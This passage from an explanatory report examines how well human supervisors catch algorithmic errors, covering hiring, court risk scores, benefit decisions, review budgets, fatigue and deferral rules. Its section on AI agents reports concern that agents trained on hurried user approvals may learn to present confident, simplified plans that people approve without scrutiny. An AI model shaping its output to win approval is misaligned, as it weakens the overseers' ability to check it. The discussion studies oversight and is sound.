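The recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The advantage of combining AI and human searches over human searches alone may therefore reflect differences between the vacancies. The benefit of reviewing the list is better established because it also appears within the same 37,070 vacancies, where the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.791 for the candidates recruiters chose from its list.

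It is not clear how the recruiters achieved this. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming, consciously or not, for more diverse shortlists. But Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, so recruiters could not simply have counted the women. The AI may have learned its bias from earlier years, when recruiters could still see names and photos.

The ratios also cannot show whether the recruiters made fewer mistakes, because Jobindex does not know which candidates employers hired. Review improved the overall figure, but men remained over-represented in about 85% of job categories.

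### Judges and risk scores

American courts provide some of the clearest examples of people making an algorithm's advice less equal. Many judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. They can ignore it, and often do.

Alex Albright found in a 2019 study that the racial gap in Kentucky's bail decisions grew after the state introduced risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite two reasons from the study: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode a low or moderate risk rating more often when the defendant was Black. Cheng and colleagues add that the final decisions were more unequal than both the judges' earlier decisions and the algorithm's recommendations.

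Through selective overriding, the judges made outcomes less equal than the advice alone would have, as did the officials in the earlier example who followed equal advice for only one group. In Allegheny County, the loose use of scores made outcomes more equal than the scores alone would have.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this and related research, including similar evidence from Stevenson and Doleac's (2024) study of sentencing in Virginia. A defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. Only race was associated with harsher treatment, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. The algorithm's influence also declined over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

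Laboratory results are mixed. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions than people who did not, and they wrongly predicted reoffending less often for both Black and white defendants. But they were less accurate than the algorithm alone, and the scores affected predictions about high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

The first randomised field trial of risk scores in a court, covering 1,891 cases, found no significant difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the score, either overall or by race or gender. Decisions made with the score matched its recommendation 70% of the time. However, Grimon and Mills point out that the trial involved only one judge.

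Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. Most of the research comes from the United States, and good studies are scarce. A judge who largely ignores an algorithm will not pass on much of its bias, but the judge's own bias remains.

### Green's case against relying on supervisors

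In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments have misplaced their trust in supervisors. Green starts from 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or proposed laws, eight are official guidance, and ten concern two controversial kinds of tool, one of them the Allegheny County system.

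Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that legislators expect supervisors to spot mistaken or biased outputs, but most of the research Green reviews suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and the official documents that do discuss research usually express doubts.

The second flaw follows from the first. Many laws allow an agency to use a risky algorithm on condition that a person has the final say. If that person cannot correct the algorithm, the condition protects nobody, but it still makes the algorithm lawful and gives the public what Green calls a "false sense of security". It also lets the agency and the company that sold the tool blame a wrong decision on the junior official who approved it.

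Public attitudes make this second problem worse. In a 2026 study of 7,651 people, participants judged a procedure fairer when it included a human, even if that person checked very little. An agency could therefore gain public trust by appointing supervisors who change almost nothing. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers behind the Washington hiring experiment, does not want to place all the responsibility on the people who use AI, since the scientists who build the systems know the risks.

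Green would have institutions examine each public algorithm before an agency adopts it, rather than ban these algorithms or let them decide alone. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned supervision works. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or does not suit the task, the agency should not use it, even with a supervisor. The agency would then publish its justification, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

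For the benefits agency, this would mean testing its supervisors before relying on them. The agency would have to show, for example, that supervisors correct enough wrongful refusals of migrants to outweigh the correct decisions they overturn, not just that they can override any refusal.

The favourable field studies are the strongest evidence against the first flaw Green alleges. Workers in Allegheny County caught wrong scores while using one of the tools whose policies Green criticises. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that systems should let people contradict the machine and help them recognise its mistakes. The results from Allegheny County, Colorado and Denmark make it hard to maintain that people in general cannot supervise algorithms.

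This reply does not undermine Green's remedy, however. Success in Pennsylvania does not show that supervisors in benefits offices, who have different files, training and workloads, would do as well, and the Commission's experiment shows how badly supervision can fail among qualified professionals. Based on that experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system of checks, in which decision-makers would also see data on their own performance and possible biases.

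Under Green's proposal, an agency could not use the algorithm in real cases until it had evidence about supervisors, but the best such evidence comes from real cases. A limited randomised trial like the one in Colorado would be one way to solve this problem. Delay could also do harm if the tool turns out to be good, as the fall in injuries in Colorado suggests.

### Why some reviewers helped and others did not

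These studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can suggest, but not prove, why supervision succeeds or fails. The explanation with the most direct evidence is the supervisor's own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues recorded the professionals' preferences before the task and found that these preferences predicted their later choices, with or without an AI. They also cite earlier research in which people relied on AI mainly when it supported what they already believed. The selective overriding in Kentucky and Virginia fits this explanation, although court records cannot show a judge's motives.

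Incentives seem to matter too, although the professionals in the Commission's experiment had a financial reason to follow the AI and mostly did not act on it. Their pay did not reward fairness, and those interviewed put their employer's interests above their own view of what was fair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions. That research comes from other settings, and none of the field studies here tested its finding.

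De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that the Allegheny workers could question the scores because they had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. If so, new staff who have always worked with scores may do worse. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, advises agencies with high staff turnover to preserve their institutional knowledge when they introduce algorithms. The study found no evidence that the link between a worker's experience and screening decisions differed by the child's race.

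But experienced people may also stop paying attention. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI. The experienced recruiters benefited more from lower-quality AI, perhaps because it kept them alert.

The most plausible explanation for the successes in child protection is that workers had information the algorithm did not use. In Colorado, the tool relied mainly on a family's history and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and found that access to the score seemed to direct discussion towards information the tool did not use, such as recent changes in the family. The benefits came mostly in the more complex cases. By contrast, the professionals in the Commission's experiment saw only a short table of characteristics,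 all of which the discriminatory AI had already used.

Extra information helps only people who can tell what is relevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, only some of whom outperformed the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

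People also need time to use what they know. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the Allegheny workers probably succeeded partly because they had time to inspect the original records, and they cite research linking time pressure to over-reliance on automated advice. At Jobindex, the gender ratio improved as recruiters paid closer attention. For vacancies where they used the AI's list, the ratio was 0.734 among the candidates they saw, 0.783 among those whose details they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. Recruiters weren't assigned to spend more or less time, so the link with effort is an inference. In busy periods, Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy.

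## How much expert time review takes, and what happens when it runs short

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on supervisors' time as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the time one careful review takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. When V × L exceeds C, either some items get no review or each gets a hastier one.

### What a limited review budget buys

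A careful review of a benefit application might take 15 minutes. At that rate, reviewing 100,000 applications would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 17 people who each spend 1,500 hours a year on files. If an agency's supervisors have only 2,500 hours a year for reviews, they can review 10,000 applications, or one in ten.

If the agency picks those applications at random, they will contain about 520 of the algorithm's 5,200 wrong decisions. With the same detection and harmful override rates (d = 0.6, h = 0.02), supervisors will fix 312 errors and add about 190. The gap between groups will narrow only slightly, from 6 percentage points to 5.6. A better-chosen set of 10,000 applications might contain half of all the errors, and the same supervisors would then fix 1,560 errors and add 148.

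| Cases reviewed | Hours | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net errors removed | Hours per net error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 25,000 | 3,120 | 1,896 | 1,224 | 20.4 |
| 10,000 at random | 2,500 | 312 | 190 | 122 | 20.4 |
| 10,000 with half the errors | 2,500 | 1,560 | 148 | 1,412 | 1.8 |

The targeted queue removes more errors than full review does, in a tenth of the time. The algorithm's own confidence scores are one way to choose cases for this queue, as the next section explains. A small amount of random review is still useful because it can find errors that the deferral rule misses.

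Some reviews take longer than others, however. Naito divides a review into identifying the kind of statement, judging it, and acting on the judgment. Overrides lengthen the last step because the supervisor has to write down reasons and perhaps ask the applicant for documents. If each override took another 15 minutes, the random queue would need about 125 extra hours and the targeted one about 430. The agency would then have to cut the targeted queue to somewhat fewer than 10,000 cases, but targeting would still have a large advantage over random review.

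### Longer queues

One sign of a shortage is delay. The simplest model of a queue treats the whole team as a single desk, with cases that arrive at random and review times that vary widely. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in cases per hour. If the team can handle ten cases an hour and eight arrive, the average is 30 minutes. It rises to two hours with 9.5 arrivals and to ten hours with 9.9. At ten or more, the backlog grows without limit. Delays rise this steeply because supervisors can't use a quiet morning to review files that have not arrived yet, and a team with little slack needs a long time to clear the backlog from one busy afternoon. Ways of scheduling the work come later, in "Sharing limited supervisor hours among cases".

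Waiting times also depend on how much reviews vary in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before a review begins:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. When c² is 1, adding the average review time gives the simple formula above.

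In the main example, a task takes a person one hour without AI, with little variation. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that comes back later as extra work. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the variability of task times (c²) rises from 0.10 to 1.25. As a result, if one task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the team is then close enough to overload for the time saved to outweigh the added variability. At the benefits agency, the work that comes back would include appeals against wrongful refusals that a hurried supervisor had confirmed.

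### Shorter reviews

An organisation with deadlines can keep its queue short by spending less time on each file. Some of the best evidence on the effects of this comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, although its examiners do not supervise an algorithm. The time they have for each application falls by 10 to 15% with each promotion in grade. For simple tools, it falls from 19.7 hours at grade GS-7 to 10.2 hours at GS-14, and for inventions in artificial intelligence, from 45.1 hours to 23.4.

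*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions. Examiners reach each grade after different numbers of years, so the study could separate the effect of time from that of experience. As the allowance roughly halves, the share of applications granted rises by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners search less for earlier inventions and make fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. Owners are less likely to renew the resulting patents, and later patents cite them less often, which suggests that many of the extra grants were mistakes.

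Haste leads to more patent grants because the law requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can give a reason for refusing it. Someone supervising an algorithm is in a similar position, since confirming a decision may take one click while overriding it requires a reason. Rushed supervisors will probably let more of the algorithm's decisions stand, both right and wrong, so d and h would both fall.

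Lack of time seems to do the most harm when the judgment is difficult. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) studied drug patents using indirect markers of validity. After a promotion, examiners' patents on secondary features, such as dosage or capsule type, were 10 percentage points less likely to be valid. Validity recovered within a year, perhaps as the examiners gained experience. Patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check against earlier inventions, showed no drop. The researchers estimate that giving examiners 50% more time would reduce the share of invalid secondary patents by 10 percentage points, and that the litigation savings alone would be roughly twice the cost.

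Reviews at the American health insurer Cigna were much shorter. Its PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepts for it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on documents and interviews, that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas spending 15 minutes on each claim would have taken 75,000 hours.

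Money explains much of this. Processing a refusal properly could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims, so Cigna had previously paid such claims without review. Appeals were unlikely to correct many mistakes, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. One patient who appealed, himself a doctor, won an outside reviewer's ruling that his $350 blood test had been necessary, but only seven months after the test. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it did not deny anyone care because reviews took place after treatment.

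Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let some of them pursue claims over the use of PxDx. The court, which had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". Three other patients could not pursue these claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases, and the patients offered no evidence in reply.

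In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had set the trial for November 2027, so whether the practice was lawful remains undecided. A similar case was under way in Connecticut.

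### Fatigue

Supervisors with enough time may still lose concentration. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, when Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Later experiments found a similar decline, called the vigilance decrement, in tasks such as baggage screening and reading medical images, although people in an experiment know that nobody will be hurt if they miss something.

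Evidence from actual cancer screening is more reassuring. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from 1.07 million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not fall as they read up to 200 examinations without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Easier cases at the end of a session are unlikely to explain this, because the same pattern appeared when two experts read the same cases in opposite orders.

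A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a small decline in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases, cancers detected fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts in both countries became more reluctant to recall women as a session went on, and that this reduced detections more in Norway because experts there may have started from a different threshold.

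The English experts could choose when to take breaks, which many office workers cannot. They took a median of 36 seconds per woman, so a short review is not always careless. A trained reader can take in a standard image quickly, whereas someone checking a benefit claim may have to compare payslips, letters and register entries.

### Rare errors

People often miss things that rarely appear. In one simulated baggage search, people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This is a problem for anyone who supervises a fairly accurate algorithm, because most of the decisions they check will be correct.

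Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Across this research, making targets rarer has raised the share missed from 10% to 30 or 40%. The average shift may be an overestimate, since smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which rarely happens in an office.

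The tendency to miss rare targets also appears outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later examined all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in ordinary work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

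At the benefits agency, the algorithm is wrong in 5.2% of randomly chosen files but in 26% of the targeted ones. The earlier calculation used the same d and h for both queues. Suppose the rarity of errors in the random queue lowers d from 0.6 to 0.4 and h from 0.02 to 0.01. Supervisors then correct 208 errors and introduce 95. The net gain falls only slightly, from 122 to 113, but 104 more applicants are left with a wrong decision that a more suspicious supervisor would have corrected. This is only an illustration, since most of the research is on searching images, which is a different task from reading files.

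It is also hard to get people to notice rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce missed targets, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. An agency that tried this with practice files could therefore raise both d and h, and the practice time would have to come out of its review budget.

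### Checking less when the risk is higher

Supervisors may also decide to skip files because they are busy, even if they are neither tired nor biased. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and then decides how long to check it. Checking one draft delays all the others in the queue. The reviewer therefore checks a draft only if its estimated risk is above

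π* = θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of the delay caused by an extra hour of checking, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and K is the cost of an error that gets through. Above this threshold, a draft with risk π gets ln(π/π*)/κ hours of checking.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same number of drafts per hour, one with more risky drafts. Risky drafts need more checking and cause more later repairs, so the queue becomes more congested and θ rises. This raises the threshold for checking a draft from a 10.6% risk of error to 32.9%. A draft with a 30% risk would get about half an hour of checking under the less risky workload and none under the riskier one, even though the riskier one uses only 62% of the team's capacity.

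These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but in the model some errors are missed because skipping those drafts is the reviewer's best policy, and training in vigilance would not change that. More staff would lower the threshold by lowering θ. A higher K would also lower the threshold, and K depends on whose losses the organisation counts. A wrongly refused applicant who never appeals may cost the benefits agency nothing, so an agency that considers only its own costs will leave too many refusals unchecked.

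### When AI agents ask for approval

AI agents carry out many steps of a task on their own, such as running code, editing files or making purchases. Many agents pause to ask the user for permission, so one task can require dozens of small reviews. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that doing these reviews weakens the abilities needed to do them.

Agents produce plans, explanations and requests faster than anyone can read them, so users begin to approve out of habit, a problem known as approval fatigue. Over time, people who mostly approve a machine's work also get less practice at doing the work themselves, which leaves them less able to recognize mistakes and less prepared to step in when a serious one occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill as an irony of automation in 1983.

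Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals from tired reviewers could also make the agents worse. If developers treat these approvals as signs of success and train later versions on them, those versions may learn to present confident, simplified plans that people approve without much thought.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person. The problem can also be hard to notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it oversight saturation and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

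The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for hasty approval. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on early research, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a complicated plan. They think better explanations and logs would help, but a tired user may not read them.

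Proposed remedies include compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. The results from English breast screening are evidence against fixed breaks for experts who can already pace themselves. Another proposal is to plant files with known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them, which would let the benefits agency measure d directly. Planting 200 of these files a year would take 50 hours, or 2% of the agency's budgeted review time.

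Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing faster than the staff. Naito shows that when the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate would roughly double the time left before overload. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to the use of AI to draft applications.

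Naito's argument concerns systems in which anyone can submit as much as they like. A benefits agency is less exposed, because the number of people who might qualify is limited, although AI could still make their applications and appeals longer. Naito proposes capping the amount of work admitted for review and making the excess wait. Applying such a cap to benefit claims would delay payments to people who need them, so an agency has more reason to be selective about which decisions it sends to a supervisor.

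## Asking when the algorithm is unsure

The simplest way to choose cases for review is to pick those the algorithm is most likely to get wrong. Many algorithms give each decision a confidence, which is an estimate of the chance that the decision is right. If the benefits agency's algorithm gives an applicant a 0.93 chance of being eligible and proposes approval, its confidence is 93% and its stated chance of error is 7%. The agency can defer every case in which the stated chance of error is above a threshold.

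### The reject rule

The classical rule for setting the threshold comes from Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern-recognition machines that could decline to give an answer. Count the harm done by one wrong decision as 1, and let c be the cost of asking a supervisor on the same scale. If a review takes £10 of staff time and the agency values the harm of a wrong decision at £200, c is 0.05. Let p be the algorithm's chance of error in a particular case. Leaving the decision to the algorithm then costs p on average, while asking a supervisor who is always right costs c. Asking is cheaper when

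p > c

so the agency should ask whenever the chance of error is above 5%.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If a supervisor decides wrongly with probability q, asking costs c + q on average, and the rule becomes

p > c + q

With c = 0.05 and q = 0.10, the threshold is 15%. The algorithm approves applicants whose chance of being eligible is above 0.85, refuses those below 0.15, and passes the rest to a supervisor. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side of the threshold matters, not the exact probability, so the algorithm approves both an applicant at 0.88 and one at 0.96.

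This version assumes that the supervisor decides from scratch and is equally likely to go wrong whether or not the algorithm is right. Supervisors who check the algorithm's proposal have a detection rate d and a harmful override rate h instead. On average, their review of a case removes p·d errors and adds (1 − p)·h, so it is worth the cost when

p > (c + h) / (d + h)

For the agency's supervisors (d = 0.6, h = 0.02), the threshold is 11.3%. If reviews cost nothing, the formula gives the 3.2% break-even point calculated earlier for full review. Setting d to 1 − q and h to q gives c + q again.

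*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost of asking for each case, so the rule can account for supervisors who are worse at some files than others. The next section explains how a system can estimate this. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule, in which the system should ask when the expected loss from the algorithm's best decision exceeds the cost of asking. If the agency counts a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a wrongful approval, and the total cost of asking is still 0.15, the system should ask about a proposed refusal once the applicant's chance of being eligible exceeds 7.5%.

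### A threshold that fits the budget

Few agencies could estimate c, but most know how many cases their supervisors can review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this situation, where the limit is how fast people can process deferred cases, and credits Chow with solving it in 1957. Franc and colleagues compare three ways of stating the problem. An organisation can set a penalty for each question, cap the error rate among the cases the algorithm decides, or fix the coverage, which is the share of cases the algorithm decides. The researchers prove that the best rule has the same form in all three. It defers every case whose expected loss is above a single threshold and chooses at random among cases exactly on it.

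To find the threshold, the agency needs held-out data, meaning past applications that were not used to train the algorithm. Its budget of 10,000 reviews requires a coverage of 90%, so it runs the algorithm on 5,000 held-out applications, sorts them by confidence and looks at the 500th from the bottom. If that application's confidence is 0.82, supervisors will receive every new application at or below 0.82. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this procedure coverage-calibration. If new applications resemble the old ones, a sample of 5,000 should give a 95% chance that the year's queue will be within about 800 of the intended 10,000.

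This calculation uses only the spread of confidence scores, but capping the error rate requires the right answers. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv use a sample with known answers to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with high probability.

### Reading a curve of error against coverage

An error–coverage curve shows the effect of each possible threshold by plotting the error rate among the cases the algorithm decides against the share of cases it decides. The table gives four points on an imaginary curve for the agency. It also gives the results of deferring cases at random and of a perfect ranking, which would defer every wrong decision before any correct one.

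| Coverage | Cases deferred | Error rate, random choice | Error rate, lowest confidence first | Error rate, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 5.2% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 80% | 20,000 | 5.2% | 2.3% | 0% |

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines the gap between the last two columns. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because some files do not contain enough information for anyone to decide them correctly. The rest can come from an algorithm too simple for the task, confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order, a small test sample, imperfect training, or new cases that differ from the old ones.

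The overall error rate keeps falling as supervisors take more cases, so the agency should decide where to stop by looking at the share of errors in each additional batch. Here the first 5,000 deferred files contain 1,820 wrong decisions, or 36%. The next 5,000 contain 780, or 15.6%, which is above both thresholds calculated earlier (15% and 11.3%). The next 10,000 also contain 780, but that is only 7.8%, below both thresholds. The agency should therefore stop at around 10,000 reviews, even if it has staff for more.

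With real data, accuracy can rise much more slowly as more cases are deferred. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, tested deferral on software that predicts whether a pupil will answer the next maths question correctly. They used data from Eedi, an online maths platform, and three existing prediction models. To measure uncertainty, they ran each model repeatedly with random parts switched off and recorded how much its predictions varied. Deferring to a teacher the 20% of predictions that varied most raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

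The deferred predictions were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the others. Teachers who checked the deferred 20% of predictions would therefore see 27 to 29% of all the errors, which is only modestly better than choosing at random. The method worked best on the hardest questions, where deferred predictions were wrong 2.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others. It deferred 16 to 23% of predictions in each of four ability groups, with the lowest rate for the weakest pupils. Whether that is fair to them depends on how many errors remain in the predictions that no teacher sees. Mitton and colleagues have not tried the system in a classroom, so its effects on learning and teachers' workload are unknown.

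### Why calibration matters

Chow's rule relies on the system's stated chance of error, so it depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Among decisions made with 95% confidence, 95% should be correct. If 20% of them are actually wrong, the 15% rule should send them all to a supervisor, but the system will defer none of them because it puts their chance of error at only 5%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. The agency could, for instance, require more confidence for refusals than for approvals.

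A rule based on a review budget is less sensitive, because it only needs the cases in the right order. If an overconfident algorithm's scores all shrink but stay in the same order, the same 10,000 applications remain at the bottom. Rabanser and Papernot show that common recalibration methods do little more than shrink or stretch the scores in this way. They bring the scores closer to the algorithm's actual accuracy but leave the error–coverage curve almost unchanged. In their tests on image recognition, averaging five separately trained models improved the curve most, because it changed the order of the cases.

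Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration within groups. Suppose that among applications with a stated 4% chance of error, the true rate is 1% in group A and 16% in group B. If group B makes up a fifth of these applications, the average is exactly 4%, so the algorithm looks perfectly calibrated. But it never defers the group B cases, even though their real chance of error is above the 15% threshold.

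### When deferring more cases makes matters worse

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies systems that rank options, such as film recommendations or hospital triage, and asks when raising the confidence threshold steadily improves the decisions that remain. Raising the threshold removes the least confident decisions, which improves average accuracy only if they were less accurate than the rest. Accuracy therefore rises or stays level with each increase in the threshold if and only if there are no "inversion zones", bands of confidence in which decisions are more accurate than those above the band.

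Doku tested this on 100,000 film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. For new users, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the system withheld up to 25% of its predictions, starting with the least confident. When the task was to predict later ratings from earlier ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 with 10% withheld, then rose to 1.035 at 25%. The system had plenty of data about some users whose tastes had since changed, so it was confident in predictions that were wrong.

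Resetting the threshold with recent data did not help, but measuring disagreement among five models reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small reversal. Doku concludes that confidence is a good guide when the problem is missing data but a poor one when the world has changed, although the evidence that it fails comes mainly from this one set of film ratings. A benefits agency could face the same problem after a change in the law, because its algorithm would be most confident about the kinds of claim it had seen most often under the old rules.

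Doku recommends grouping held-out decisions into bands of confidence and checking that accuracy rises from each band to the next. A system that sorted 10,000 hospital stays into types of care passed this test, with accuracy rising from 23% in the lowest band to 94% in the highest. But passing does not make a system useful. At a threshold that gave 93% accuracy, this one could handle only 3% of the stays, leaving staff with the other 97%.

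### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to decide when a robot should consult a person. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave should ask which bowl if there is a metal one and a plastic one on the counter.

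The method needs a calibration set, a few hundred past cases with known answers. For each one, the system computes 1 minus its confidence in the correct answer, so a high score means it had little confidence in that answer. With N cases and a target hit rate of 1 − ε, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score s at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The set for a new case then contains every answer with a confidence of at least 1 − s. The system acts when the set contains one answer and asks for help when it contains more.

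Suppose the agency has 400 calibration cases and wants a hit rate of 98%. It takes the 393rd score, which might be 0.70, and keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 0.30. An applicant with a 0.9 chance of being eligible gets an approval. For an applicant with a 0.6 chance, both approval and refusal remain, so the case goes to a supervisor. The system defers every application where the chance of being eligible is between 0.3 and 0.7.

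The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are poorly calibrated, as long as new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Poor scores make the system ask for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target success rate of 85%, Ren and colleagues found that a robot planning with Google's PaLM 2 asked for help in 67% of cases. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters regardless of content, the robot still met the target but asked in 86% of cases. When sorting toy food, the robot completed 74% of trials while asking for help at 58% of steps, and 38% of trials when it never asked. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 24% less help than the alternatives.

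For the agency, the guarantee has three limits. First, it assumes that the person always answers correctly, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Second, it fixes the hit rate but not the number of questions. On the imaginary curve above, reducing the algorithm's remaining errors to no more than 2% of all applications would take almost 18,000 reviews, nearly twice the budget. Third, the 98% is an average over everyone, so the guarantee would still hold if the remaining 2% were 2,000 people from group B, a tenth of that group.

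The sets can also help the person who receives the case. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports three experiments in which people were more accurate when they saw conformal sets than when they saw a fixed number of likely answers, though they did not always decide faster. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set does not show which of its answers is more credible. A benefits supervisor who sees "approve or refuse" learns only that the algorithm is unsure.

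### Confident errors from biased records

All of these methods judge the algorithm against recorded answers, so they fail when the records themselves are discriminatory. Suppose that 1,000 of the agency's applicants each year have worked only abroad, and that 95% of them are eligible. In the past, officials refused 90% of the eligible applicants of this kind, as well as all the ineligible ones. *How to be fair?* (2024) shows that under this sort of label bias, the probabilities in the records are a linear function of the true ones. Here the recorded chance of approval is

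(1 − 0.90) × 0.95 = 0.095

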